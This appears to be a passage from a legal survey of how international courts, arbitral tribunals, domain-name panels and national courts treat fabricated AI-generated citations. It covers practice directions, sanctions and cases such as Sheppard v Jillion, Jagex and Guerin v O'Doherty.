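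The Dispute Tribunal's judges revised their *Practice Direction on Legal Representation* (2012) in October 2025, the month of the *Pajtic* order, but it still does not mention AI. It confirms that the 2016 code binds counsel, along with national bar rules for those who have a licence and staff rules for those who work for the UN. Whatever counsel files counts as the client's own act. If a party has several counsel, one must lead and make all the submissions unless the judge agrees otherwise. A similar rule in Strasbourg would help when two lawyers act for the same party and their observations are faulty, because at least one of them would clearly be responsible.

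The Appeals Tribunal has a filing rule, unrelated to AI, that helps expose invented judgments. Under the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Forms/Filing Guidelines*, which refer to the Appeals Tribunal's own practice direction, a party who relies on a judgment must attach a copy, unless it comes from one of the two UN tribunals. A lawyer who has unknowingly cited an invented judgment of the International Labour Organization's staff tribunal will find out when she tries to download it. But the rule does little about misused citations, because she can attach a real judgment without reading it. A dishonest party could also attach a fake.

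Forged documents have reached the UN tribunals. In one case, which the UN Office of Administration of Justice summarised as *2025-UNAT-1529* (2025), the Organization exposed forgeries through online research. The Appeals Tribunal saw no apparent reason why the Organization could not verify documents with the resources it had. It allowed the appeal in part and sent the case back. Checking an opponent's citations should be even less controversial, because judgments are public. Both tribunals can award costs against a party who manifestly abuses the proceedings, which is probably their strongest sanction against a self-represented litigant who keeps citing invented cases.

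The UN's list of tribunal documents, *Key Documents*, includes practice directions on motions and records, as well as toolkits for people without lawyers. Neither tribunal appears to have a practice direction on AI.

### Patent and trade mark disputes

The Unified Patent Court decides patent cases between private parties for the EU States that have joined it. It has no well-known rule on AI, but its existing rule against misrepresentation is unusually well suited to false citations. In a March 2026 order on evidence, the Unified Patent Court (2026) recalled that Rule 284 generally obliges representatives not to misrepresent facts. The rule also covers misrepresenting cases, and a representative breaches it if she had good reason to know that what she wrote was false. A lawyer who files a chatbot's citations without reading the cases would struggle to argue that she had no such reason. Under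 Rule 291, the court can exclude a representative after hearing her, but only from the case in hand.

The March 2026 order concerned a request to inspect an opponent's evidence without warning the opponent first. The court requires applicants to disclose more in these cases because the judge has only their account of the facts. This duty concerns facts, but the reason for it applies equally to case-law, since an invented judgment is most dangerous when no opponent is there to look it up.

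The European Patent Office (EPO) is a separate treaty organisation and not part of the EU. Its Boards of Appeal have dealt with AI text in a different form, namely chatbot answers that parties openly offered as evidence. According to GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO*, parties in two cases used ChatGPT to show how a "skilled person" would understand a patent. The skilled person is an imaginary specialist through whose eyes patent law reads the document. The boards gave three reasons for dismissing the answers:

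- A chatbot may draw on documents published after the date that matters for the patent.
- The user does not know what data the chatbot was trained on.
- The answer can change with the wording of the question.

IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person* reports that the board revoked the patent in one of the two cases, decided in April 2025. In a third case, a party quoted Microsoft Copilot on the security of computer chips. The board accepted that the answer might well be correct, but held that a chatbot's answer was not suitable evidence in itself and needed support from independent sources. GJE describes no case in which a party cited a fabricated decision. A labelled chatbot answer is a much smaller problem than a false citation, because the judges can see where it came from and discount it.

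A patent attorney who cited an invented decision could face professional discipline. European patent attorneys belong to an institute called epi, the closest equivalent to an international bar in this field. In November 2024 it adopted guidelines that tell members to understand their AI tools, protect confidential information and check any output thoroughly, and hold them responsible for the final product. The guidelines are not a rule of the boards, but they have some force. When members asked whether a firm could use AI unless the client objected in writing, epi's *Opinion from PCC on Interpretation of the Guidelines on AI* also considered the question under the profession's disciplinary regulation and code of conduct. Penalties under that regulation range from a warning to removal from the list of representatives. The boards can also order a party to pay costs for an abuse of procedure.

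The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs, has its own boards of appeal. The boards do not appear to have an AI rule for parties or a reported case of fabricated citations. But their *Boards of Appeal Action Plan 2026–2030* attributes the growing length of submissions partly to parties' use of AI, and longer submissions usually contain more citations to check.

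Experience in the United Kingdom suggests that the EUIPO's boards should expect such a case. IPKat's *Likely to confuse* (2026) describes four British trade mark matters from 2025, most involving people without lawyers, in which tribunals warned about AI. In one, Phillip Johnson, hearing an appeal, found it understandable that such people would trust AI to write something better than they could, but he stressed how risky this was for any tribunal. Small businesses in EU trade mark disputes have much the same temptation to rely on AI.

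### Policies for judges and staff

An international body's internal AI policy does not bind the lawyers who appear before it. Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* describes Communication No 1/2026, which applies to the EUIPO's own staff, although the article's title does not make this clear. A trade mark lawyer who files an invented judgment therefore does not breach it. The communication replaced guidelines from 2023 and covers prompts, personal data, four levels of confidentiality and the checking of AI output.

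The EPO Boards of Appeal (2026) reported similar work. Some of their members have tested Microsoft Copilot, and in October 2025 the boards published two internal papers. One describes possible uses of AI, and the other explains which tasks members may delegate to it and which they must do themselves. The boards are also studying whether to record hearings and process the transcripts with AI. The EPO's guidelines for 2026 have a new section on AI that links to the Office's policy, according to Mondaq's *2026 EPO Guidelines*. Those guidelines are for the Office's examiners and do not bind the boards.

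If a judge uses AI to summarise observations that cite an invented judgment, the summary may repeat the citation without any warning. A court that lets its staff use AI therefore has an extra reason to insist that lawyers check their citations and that staff open the cited judgments.

### Courts that would rely on general powers

There is no well-known AI rule for parties, and no well-known case of fabricated citations, at the International Court of Justice, the International Criminal Court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the EU's two courts in Luxembourg, or the Inter-American and African human rights courts. Such rules or cases may still exist. A registrar can deal with a bad citation by letter, and some filings are confidential, especially in criminal cases.

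On 17 December 2025, the International Court of Justice amended its rule on interim orders as part of a wider review of its procedures. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that the public can now read the parties' reports on whether they have complied with these orders. The amendment has nothing to do with AI. The Court has no disciplinary code for counsel, and a State may choose almost anyone to speak for it.

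If a State cited an invented arbitral award about a maritime boundary to the International Court of Justice, the judges' best tool would be Article 49 of the Court's Statute. It lets them call on the State's agent to produce any document or supply any explanation, and they formally note any refusal. Having to admit before the whole Court that the award did not exist would probably be punishment enough for the State. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can also ask the parties for evidence and explanations.

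The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a much more detailed disciplinary system. Its code of conduct for counsel forbids them to deceive or knowingly mislead the Court, and obliges them to correct any erroneous statement, including one made by an assistant, as soon as possible after they discover it. The penalties are an admonishment, a public reprimand, a fine of up to €30,000, a suspension of up to two years and a permanent ban. The Romanian lawyer's two years would be the longest temporary suspension available at the ICC, which adds to the doubt about whether her penalty was proportionate. The code covers counsel for the defence, victims and States, while prosecutors have a separate code.

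The Court of Justice of the EU and the General Court can exclude a lawyer whose conduct is incompatible with the proper administration of justice, but they must hear her first and give reasons. The exclusion covers only the proceedings in question, as at the Unified Patent Court. The courts can also write to her regulator, which may matter more to her in the long run. Individuals and companies cannot appear before these courts without a lawyer, so there is nearly always a lawyer to hold responsible for a false citation.

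The two other regional human rights courts have less specific powers. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can ask victims, their representatives and the State for any explanation it considers useful. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has an inherent power to adopt whatever procedure the ends of justice require. Either could order a representative to produce the judgments she cites. It is less clear whether either could exclude her from all future cases. A court that tried might face the same objection the European Court faced in 2018, when its rules did not mention a permanent ban.

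| Court or tribunal | Who uses it | AI rule for parties | Known incident | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean Court of Justice | Individuals, firms, States | Yes, February 2025 | None known | Costs; rejection or less weight |
| UN Dispute Tribunal | UN staff and the UN | None known | Nearly all citations wrong in *Pajtic*; no mention of AI | Disregard citations; costs; bar counsel |
| UN Appeals Tribunal | UN staff and the UN | None known | Forged documents, not citations | Return filings; costs |
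| ILO Administrative Tribunal | Staff of other international bodies | None known | None known | Summary dismissal of hopeless complaints |
| Unified Patent Court | Mostly companies | None known | None known | Duty not to misrepresent; exclusion from the case |
| EPO Boards of Appeal | Patent owners and challengers | None known | Chatbot answers offered as evidence | Give no weight; costs; professional discipline |
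| EUIPO Boards of Appeal | Trade mark and design owners | None known | None known | Costs |
| EU Court of Justice and General Court | States, EU bodies, firms, individuals | None known | None known | Exclusion from the case; notice to regulator |
| International Criminal Court | Prosecution, defence, victims | None known | None known | Fine; suspension; permanent ban |
| Inter-American Court | Victims and States | None known | None known | Demand explanations |
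| African Court | Individuals, NGOs, States | None known | None known | Inherent power over procedure |
| International Court of Justice | States | None known | None known | Demand documents and explanations |
| Law of the Sea Tribunal | Mostly States | None known | None known | Demand evidence and explanations |

### Private parties and States

The one AI rule and the clearest citation problem both come from courts that hear private people. The International Court of Justice and the Law of the Sea Tribunal, where States usually hire specialist counsel, have neither. This may be because nobody else checks the draft of a sole practitioner or a party without a lawyer. A State's team of professors and partners from large law firms has more people who could notice an unfamiliar judgment, and the opposing State's team has an incentive to find a fabricated one.

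The International Court of Justice has too few cases to test this explanation. It had 26 pending on 30 April 2025, according to a United Nations budget document. Each side files one main pleading, and the Court may authorise a second round. Suppose every case produced four pleadings, 104 in all, and one pleading in a thousand contained a fabricated citation. The chance that none of the 104 would contain one is 0.999^104, or about 90%. Even if the rate were one in a hundred, the chance would still be about 35%. At the lower rate, 10,000 sets of observations in Strasbourg would include about ten with fabricated citations. The lack of a scandal in The Hague would therefore be unsurprising even if States' lawyers were no more careful than anyone else.

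Not all States are well staffed either. One of the Court's advisory proceedings in 2024 involved 96 States and 11 international organisations, according to the United Nations. In a group that large, some governments have very few international lawyers, and a small ministry with a deadline may be as tempted to use a chatbot as a sole practitioner is.

Legal tradition may explain the Caribbean Court's AI rule better than the type of litigant does. The court is partly a shared supreme court, hearing appeals from common-law countries, where judges routinely issue practice directions and several national courts had already published rules on AI. The General Court of the EU also hears many companies and individuals, particularly in trade mark and staff cases, but has no known AI rule, which suggests that private litigants alone are not enough to produce one. Both explanations are guesses, because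 there is only one rule to explain.

The type of litigant matters more when choosing a remedy. Exclusion works against a lawyer who brings many cases, as in Strasbourg, but it is useless against a UN employee who represents himself and would be diplomatically awkward against a State's agent. Disregarding a false citation, after giving the party a short time to correct it, works against all three. Judge Wallace did this in a three-page order without an AI rule.

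## International arbitration and international commercial courts

An arbitral tribunal could deal with false citations just as Judge Wallace did, but outsiders would seldom hear about it. In commercial arbitration, companies agree, usually in the original contract, to send their disputes to arbitrators instead of a court. The hearings are private and the award is often confidential. The tribunal also ends with the case, so arbitrators who catch a lawyer citing invented judgments can't monitor her in later cases, and the next tribunal she appears before has no record of what happened.

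Investment arbitration, in which a foreign investor brings a claim against a State, is more open. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, administers many of these cases. Under its 2022 rules, it publishes tribunals' orders and decisions, with redactions, and it may publish the award unless a party objects within 60 days. The pleadings normally stay private unless the parties agree to release them. If a tribunal notices that a pleading cites an invented award and ignores the citation, the fabrication may not appear in any published document. There is no well-known ruling in which an investment tribunal found that counsel had cited fabricated authorities, but that is weak evidence that no counsel has done so.

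In a 2025 court filing, the video game company Valve said an arbitrator in an American arbitration had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented its opponent there. The lawyer had submitted a letter brief with numerous AI-fabricated citations on core issues. Valve mentioned the sanction while defending an award that the opponent wanted to overturn, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, quoted the filing. Valve's account is not neutral, since it had an interest in embarrassing its opponent. Without the court case, the sanction would probably have stayed private.

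### When a false citation reaches the award

A false citation that nobody notices can do lasting harm in arbitration, because the losing party usually cannot appeal on the law and a court can annul an award only on narrow grounds. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, in a Quebec healthcare dispute the arbitrator himself relied on five authorities that did not exist (three court judgments, an arbitral award and an academic article) and on a real labour decision that did not support his point.

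Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reported that the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. This was apparently the first time a state court had set aside an award drafted with AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The challengers had argued that the award was contrary to public policy and that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI. The court rejected the first argument, holding that an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, even on a matter of public policy.

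A party that loses because of an opponent's false citations may have little recourse. If the winning side's lawyer had supplied the same fabricated citations and the arbitrator had weighed them himself, he would have made the same errors of law without delegating anything to a machine. The award might well have survived unless the loser could prove fraud. Someone therefore has to find false citations before the arbitrator issues the award.

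In investment cases, each side normally files copies of its legal authorities as numbered exhibits, which helps to expose invented awards in the same way as the UN Appeals Tribunal's filing rule. This practice is less common in small commercial cases.

### What the guidelines require

Two private bodies have written the best-known guidelines on AI in arbitration. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), an American non-profit that promotes arbitration of technology disputes, published its guidelines in April 2024. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, published its own in 2025 and updated them that September. Either set is binding only if the parties agree to it or the tribunal adopts it.

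The SVAMC text is clearer on verification than Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025). Under SVAMC's Guideline 4, lawyers must review AI output for factual and legal accuracy before using it in a submission, and they are responsible for any errors they leave uncorrected. Article 3.4 of the Ciarb guideline provides that using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility, unless the parties and the tribunal agree otherwise in writing. Article 8.3 advises arbitrators to verify AI output independently, but the main text does not advise parties to do the same. Parties take on an explicit duty to verify under the guideline only if they sign a template agreement in an appendix, which commits them to make "reasonable efforts" to verify sources before filing and to correct any inaccuracy they find later.

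Under the SVAMC guidelines, parties need not disclose their use of AI by default, though a tribunal may decide otherwise in a particular case. Ciarb leaves more to the tribunal, which can impose a duty to disclose after consulting the parties. Its model order requires anyone who makes a "High Risk AI Use" to name the tool and identify the passages it drafted. The other side then has seven days to comment, and the first side has seven more to reply. The list of high-risk uses is left blank, so the tribunal has to decide whether to include ordinary legal drafting. Including it could lead to two weeks of correspondence about every AI-assisted pleading, which would be a poor use of time. Ciarb's template agreement is more useful for citations because it lets the tribunal investigate how a party used a tool, including by asking for the prompts.

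Both texts mention adverse inferences and costs as consequences. An adverse inference is an assumption against a party on a disputed fact, typically because it withheld a document. It makes little sense as a response to an invented judgment, since the tribunal can look up the law. Costs are more practical. But under Articles 4.7 and 7.7 of the Ciarb guideline, both consequences follow from a breach of the tribunal's own directions on AI or disclosure. If the tribunal gave none, it has to rely on its general powers.

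| | SVAMC guidelines (2024) | Ciarb guideline (2025) | ICSID rules (2022) and ICC rules (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Lawyers must review AI output | Responsibility unchanged; duty to verify only in the template agreement | No AI provision |
| Disclosure | Not generally required | Tribunal may require it | No AI provision |
| Consequences | Exclusion of material, adverse inferences, costs | Adverse inferences, costs, other measures | Costs that reflect the parties' conduct |
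| When it applies | If adopted | If adopted | In every case under those rules |

The last column covers ICSID and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a Paris-based body that administers many commercial arbitrations. The rules of both predate ChatGPT. The London Court of International Arbitration has long gone further on lawyers' conduct in general. Under its rules, a tribunal can reprimand or caution a lawyer personally for knowingly making a false statement to it, but this does not cover a lawyer who trusted a chatbot.

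Smaller institutions have also issued guidance. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre (VIAC) has a non-binding note on AI, which it recommends adapting to each case. The New Zealand Dispute Resolution Centre's *Practice Note* covers AI use by parties, witnesses, experts and tribunals but does not override what the parties have agreed. The law firm Freshfields suggests that tribunals could require parties to certify that a human has reviewed their submissions. If a careless lawyer signed a false certificate, a sanction would be easier to justify. A certificate that someone had opened every cited authority would be better still, because a quick read of the draft also counts as human review.

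### Domain-name disputes

Disputes over internet domain names supply most of the public examples, because the decisions are published. Suppose a stranger registers a company's trade mark as a web address. The company can complain under the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), often to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva. A panel of one or three specialists decides on written submissions. The company must prove three things:

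- that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark
- that the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in it
- that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith.

The panel can cancel or transfer the name, but it cannot fine anyone or award costs. The loser can still go to court, so this is not arbitration in the strict sense.

In a 2025 case, a Virginia estate agent without a lawyer tried to take the domain name upscaleavenues.com from a former business partner. He cited many fictional decisions, according to Domain Name Wire's *RDNH real estate broker files cybersquatting claim with bogus citations* (2025). Other decisions were real but involved different parties from those he named. Meuwissen's *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence* reports that the WIPO panelist called the use of AI "the most charitable interpretation"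 of the complaint. The panelist rejected the complaint and found reverse domain name hijacking, a bad-faith attempt to use the procedure to take somebody's domain name.

Another 2025 complaint misused the *WIPO Overview*, a summary of panels' settled views, and misquoted the complainant's own evidence. Meuwissen reports that the panelist couldn't tell whether the cause was AI, carelessness by the complainant or his attorney, or an attempt to mislead, and found all three equally troubling. Domain Name Wire's *Another AI-assisted UDRP complaint* (2025) reports that in a separate domain-name case, a panelist named Low was "extremely troubled" by citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the claim. Low called the citations misleading whether or not the complainant had acted deliberately.

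The most careful discussion of fabricated citations came in WIPO's *Jagex Limited v. R.S.H Grinder, GSS* (2026). Jagex, which makes the game *RuneScape*, had tried to obtain the domain name grinderscape.org through a different provider and lost in February 2026. The registrant's response in that case cited a nonexistent decision, *Dogpile, Inc. v. Dogpyle*, and an invented passage from the *WIPO Overview*. Jagex filed again at WIPO, arguing that the fabrications had made the first proceeding unfair.

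The three panelists refused to hear the case again. Misconduct justifies refiling only if it influenced the earlier result, and they gave four reasons for thinking it had not:

1. The first panelist had rejected the complaint because the names were not confusingly similar. The invented passages concerned other issues.
2. Both inventions happened to state genuine principles, which the first panelist should have known anyway.
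3. Her decision did not depend on whether the registrant was credible.
4. Jagex had already pointed out the false citations in the first case.

The panel still called the use of fictitious references "serious misconduct". Deliberately inventing them is evidence of bad faith, and negligently filing them is at the very least reckless. A later case could justify refiling.

The outcome exposes a gap in the domain-name system. A panel can declare that a complainant abused the procedure, but it cannot make that finding against a registrant, who risks only a loss of credibility. The *Jagex* registrant kept the name. The second reason is also a little generous. A party who invents a citation falsely claims that an earlier panel agreed, even if the citation states the law correctly, and getting the law right in that way is more a matter of luck than of honesty.

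Panels have not objected to AI itself. According to Meuwissen, one panel held that the content of a submission matters, not its origin, while another doubted that a response written by a language model would inspire confidence unless the panel could see the prompt. WIPO's note on AI lets panelists ask parties to disclose their use of it. Asking for the prompt may help a panelist assess an invented story about a business, but it adds little when a case is invented, because looking up the case is quicker.

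### Excluding counsel: two ICSID rulings

The ICSID Convention has no express rule allowing a tribunal to exclude a lawyer. Two tribunals had to decide whether they could do so anyway, in each case because a party had brought in a new lawyer with links to one of the arbitrators. Neither case involved false citations.

*Hrvatska Elektroprivreda v. Slovenia* was a claim by Croatia's national electricity company over a nuclear power plant. Shortly before the hearing, Slovenia disclosed that its team included a London barrister from the same chambers as the tribunal's president. The Croatian company objected, though an English lawyer might have seen no problem, because barristers in the same chambers are self-employed and may appear against each other. In May 2008 the tribunal ruled that the barrister could take no further part in the case. It reasoned that a party may generally choose its own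 lawyers, but not in a way that undermines a tribunal already in place. It also relied on a tribunal's inherent power, which needs no written rule, to protect the integrity of its proceedings, and gave heavy weight to Slovenia's late disclosure.

The tribunal in *Rompetrol v. Romania* reached the opposite result in January 2010. The investor, an oil company, had replaced its lead counsel with a lawyer who used to work at the same firm as the arbitrator the company had appointed. Romania asked the tribunal to remove the lawyer, and the tribunal refused. It doubted how far any power to remove counsel extended, and it held that a tribunal should use such a power only rarely and in compelling circumstances. It suggested that the Slovenian ruling was better understood as a sanction for late disclosure in that case than as a general rule.

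The facts explain part of the difference. In the first case the professional link was current and was disclosed on the eve of the hearing, while in the second it had already ended. Romania also did not ask for the arbitrator's removal, which made it hard to argue that the tribunal's integrity was at stake. But the tribunals also disagreed on principle. The first started from its duty to protect the proceedings, and the second from a party's right to choose its lawyer and the lack of any written power to interfere.

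A lawyer who files invented awards threatens the integrity of the case more directly than a barrister who shares chambers with the tribunal's president. Under the reasoning in *Hrvatska*, a tribunal could exclude her if she kept doing it. A tribunal that followed *Rompetrol* would first ask whether it could solve the problem by disregarding the citations, and for a single bad pleading it nearly always could. Arbitrators also have reason to be cautious because a client whose lawyer is removed in the middle of a case may later challenge the award on the ground that it had no fair chance to present its arguments. A tribunal can exclude a lawyer only from the case before it, whereas an exclusion under Rule 44D covers every case in Strasbourg.

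The ICC's 2021 arbitration rules expressly allow a tribunal to exclude new lawyers who create a conflict of interest with an arbitrator. That power does not extend to lawyers who cite invented cases.

### Costs and referral to a home bar

A costs order is the easiest sanction for a tribunal to impose, because tribunals already allocate costs. Suppose the opposing lawyer, who charges €400 an hour, spends six hours establishing that eight cited awards do not exist. The tribunal can order the party at fault to pay the €2,400, even if that party wins the case. This compensates the opponent fairly, but it will not deter anybody in a dispute over €50 million.

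A tribunal's costs order usually falls on the client, because the lawyer is not a party to the arbitration agreement. The client then has to recover the money from the lawyer. Courts can penalise the lawyer directly, and those in Singapore have made lawyers personally pay costs for citing fictitious authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*. A tribunal can hold the responsible lawyer partly accountable by naming her in its reasons, which the client will read.

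Referral to the lawyer's home bar is the more serious threat because it puts the licence at risk, but confidentiality complicates it. A tribunal that sends a pleading to a regulator may breach the parties' agreement, so it should ask for their consent or check whether the applicable law permits a report. The party whose lawyer filed the pleading is unlikely to consent. The opposing party may want to report the lawyer but may owe the same duty of confidence. A representative may also hold more than one licence, or none, because many arbitration rules let parties choose representatives who are not lawyers. The parties could solve most of these problems in advance by agreeing, in the first procedural order, that the tribunal may report fabricated citations to any regulator concerned.

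### The Qatar International Court

International commercial courts compete with arbitration for business disputes, but unlike arbitral tribunals they issue public judgments and can punish contempt. The Qatar International Court is formally the Civil and Commercial Court of the Qatar Financial Centre (QFC). It is a Qatari court that issues its judgments in the name of the Emir, and only its caseload and bench are international. Its president, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, was formerly the most senior judge in England and Wales.

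The QFC Court's *Jonathan David Sheppard v Jillion LLC* (2025) began as an employment claim. On 29 September 2025 a lawyer practising in Dubai emailed the court to ask for more time to file the employer's defence. He cited two decisions of the court that did not exist, *Al Khor International School v. Gulf Contracting Co.* and *Doha Bank v. KPMG*.

At 6.01 the next morning the employee, who had no lawyer, told the court that he could not find *Doha Bank* and asked for its reference. Less than three hours later the Registry ordered the lawyer to produce both cases by four that afternoon. The lawyer replied that he could not access copies on the court's website and asked the court to disregard the citations. After a further order he blamed copying errors, wrong research and incomplete databases. He sent screenshots of a Google search only after the Registry asked again on 1 October. According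 to the *Annual Review 2025* of QICDRC, the body that runs the court, he admitted that Google's AI had generated the cases and that he had not verified them.

Contempt required proof of intention, so carelessness would not have been enough. Lord Thomas reasoned that by the second half of 2025 no lawyer could doubt the need to check a case supplied by AI, and that citing one unchecked is ordinarily reckless. He found that this lawyer had gone beyond recklessness and acted intentionally, because the lawyer claimed he could not access the judgments and revealed their source only after repeated orders. The evasive replies are good evidence that the lawyer tried to hide the mistake, but weaker evidence that he knew the cases were false when he first cited them, and the judgment does not clearly separate the two.

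The judge found contempt but imposed no penalty beyond publication of the judgment. He withheld the lawyer's name, "not without very considerable hesitation", because this was the court's first such case and the legal profession in the Gulf is small. The Qatar court let the lawyer go on practising before it despite finding intentional misconduct. The Strasbourg Court was harsher, excluding the Romanian lawyer for two years although it reported no finding of intent. Both lawyers stayed anonymous, but the Qatar court published its full reasons, including the two invented names, so other lawyers can see what went wrong.

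The court published a draft practice direction with the judgment and issued the final version on 6 January 2026. The QFC Court's *Practice Direction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), No. 1 of that year, welcomes AI for its potential to reduce cost. It applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. Its main provisions on citations are these:

- Users must check all citations against primary sources or recognised legal databases. The wording covers every citation, including those a person found without AI.
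- Submitting fabricated or unverifiable citations is a breach of duty.
- Nobody has to declare the use of AI unless the court asks. If it does, users must identify the passages concerned and explain how they verified them, if necessary in an affidavit, which is a sworn statement.
- The court will disregard submissions that contain fictitious cases. It may also order costs, refer the matter to a professional regulator or start contempt proceedings.

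The third provision resembles the Caribbean Court of Justice's direction but carries heavier sanctions. Users must verify the legal accuracy of AI-generated material, including whether a real case supports the point for which it is cited, but the promise to disregard submissions mentions only fictitious citations. In *Sheppard*, Lord Thomas had also warned that future sanctions would include naming the lawyer or firm, with "consequent public disgrace". The direction does not list this sanction, though a court that publishes its judgments hardly needs a special power to name a lawyer or firm in them.

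### Disclosure in Dubai

The courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) also belong to one State and hear commercial cases from many. They issued guidance on AI in 2023, more than two years before Qatar. UNCITRAL's *AI and Courts* (2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group on dispute resolution, describes that guidance as requiring parties to disclose any AI-generated content. Parties must also make sure that the content is up to date, relevant and based on accurate data.

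A lawyer who checks every citation but does not disclose that she used a chatbot would therefore comply in Doha but not in Dubai. Qatar's approach looks more durable. The presentation questions whether disclosure will remain practical when more than half of law firms are deploying AI tools. A judge who receives the same declaration with nearly every filing also learns very little from it.

The Dubai guidance also warns that anyone who makes a false statement in a document verified by a statement of truth, without honestly believing it, may be in contempt. That wording suits statements of fact better than citations of case-law. In *Sheppard* the invented cases first appeared in an ordinary email, and the lawyer signed a statement of truth only later, when he had to explain them. The Dubai warning might have applied to his explanation, but probably not to the citations.

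## How national courts regulate and punish false citations

Qatar's commercial court wrote its AI rule after a single case, but judges elsewhere have seen many more. Damien Charlotin's database listed 2,184 matters on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, so the count tripled in less than ten months. Some of the new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

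The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. It had 76 entries on 3 September 2026, according to Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and reached 100 eight weeks later. When he began writing about the subject in February 2025, he knew of two or three cases. He expected better technology to solve the problem by now, and he admits in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he was wrong.

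### What the counts include and miss

Both totals include cases in which no lawyer was punished. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry may record only a warning, and the person who filed the document often had no lawyer. Vaquill counts 885 US entries that concern people who represented themselves and 587 that involve a lawyer.

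Lee's list is even looser. It mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors with related false citations, and one judgment may have more than one entry. He provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves, including lawyers who do so, and 18% to other lawyers and law firms. The rest are mixed or unclear.

Both lists miss errors that nobody noticed, false citations that a lawyer withdrew after a letter from her opponent, and those that a judge dealt with orally. Courts that publish most of their decisions in searchable English will supply more entries than courts that publish few, so the American share of 68% is poor evidence that American lawyers are more careless. Neither list can give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-drafted documents lawyers have filed without error.

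### Ireland's practice directions

In March 2026 the Irish Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal by Gemma O'Doherty, a former journalist who wanted the courts to strike out a defamation claim against her. She had prepared her written submissions with AI, and they cited authorities that "simply did not exist", according to the Irish Examiner's *Judge reveals Gemma O'Doherty used AI to prepare legal case*. Her opponent's lawyers had spent time and money looking for them. In the judgment, *Guerin v O'Doherty*, Ms Justice Costello issued guidance saying, among other things, that litigants should tell the court and their opponents if they had used AI to prepare their papers.

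On 29 July, the President of the High Court issued Practice Direction HC 142, which adopts most of the *Guerin* guidance but drops the general duty to disclose AI use, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026). Costello, the President of the Court of Appeal, had proposed that duty four months earlier but also dropped it in a companion direction, CA 16. Under both directions, people must disclose their use of AI only when the court tells them to, as Irish Legal News' *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts* explains.

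The High Court's direction, HC 142, and the Circuit Court's, CC 34, both took effect on 1 September 2026. HC 142 covers every document that anyone prepares for civil proceedings after that date, even if the case began earlier. CC 34 also covers criminal cases.

The verification rule is the best part of HC 142. Users must confirm that every case, statute, textbook and article they cite exists and supports the legal proposition they cite it for. A person has to control the checking, so asking the same chatbot again, or a different one, does not count. But a lawyer may open and read the original judgment inside an AI product, which is a sensible exception now that the big legal databases have chatbots built in.

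HC 142 also explains what to do about a mistake. A solicitor who cannot find a judgment that her opponent has cited should first raise it with him, and go to the court only if he does not respond properly within a reasonable time. A lawyer who finds such an error in his own document must tell the court and the other parties without delay, explain it, and supply a corrected document with a second copy that marks the changes. He normally pays the costs of doing so. This procedure doesn't promise leniency, but it gives an honest lawyer a clear way to admit a mistake, which the Strasbourg rules lack.

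The direction is stricter about evidence. A witness must declare that nobody used generative AI to produce the substance of her statement, including by "rephrasing" it. DSBA's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026), a notice to Dublin solicitors, reproduces the wording and warns that changing an affidavit later may mean swearing it again. Spell-checking is allowed, but a witness with poor English who asked a chatbot to tidy up her sentences could not honestly sign the declaration, even if she supplied every fact herself.

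Expert witnesses may use AI for substantive work if they disclose it, and they must verify the literature they cite. *AI in High Court Documents* (McNicholas, 2026) gives the example of medical negligence claims, where a chatbot might invent a journal article or misstate a clinical guideline. Judges are less likely to recognise a false medical reference than a false legal one, so verification may be the more valuable safeguard.

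A party who breaches HC 142 risks an adverse costs order, the rejection of all or part of a document, or the loss of the whole claim or defence. A lawyer may also have to pay costs personally, and the court may refer her to her professional body or to the Legal Services Regulatory Authority, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026). Lawyers who cite genuine authorities inaccurately may also be referred, according to the Irish news report *Using AI in court?* in The Journal.

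People without lawyers owe the court the same accuracy. The Irish Courts Service's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* tells them in plain words to get a copy of each source, check that it is real, and check that their document matches what the source says. This is good advice, though a person who has never read a judgment may not be able to tell whether one supports her argument.

### Northern Ireland and Australia

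Northern Ireland's Lady Chief Justice signed a similar direction on 23 November 2026. From 6 January 2027, users must verify AI material independently, without relying on another AI system, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*. The court may ask about AI use when fairness requires it. It can reject documents, exclude evidence, order costs or refer lawyers to their regulator.

In *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction*, Keers welcomes the safeguards but objects that people without lawyers have the same duties but may lack the means to meet them. He also points out that the direction does not apply to tribunals. That gap looks significant because the Employment Tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal and the Upper Tribunal together account for 61% of Lee's UK entries, although those figures are not specific to Northern Ireland.

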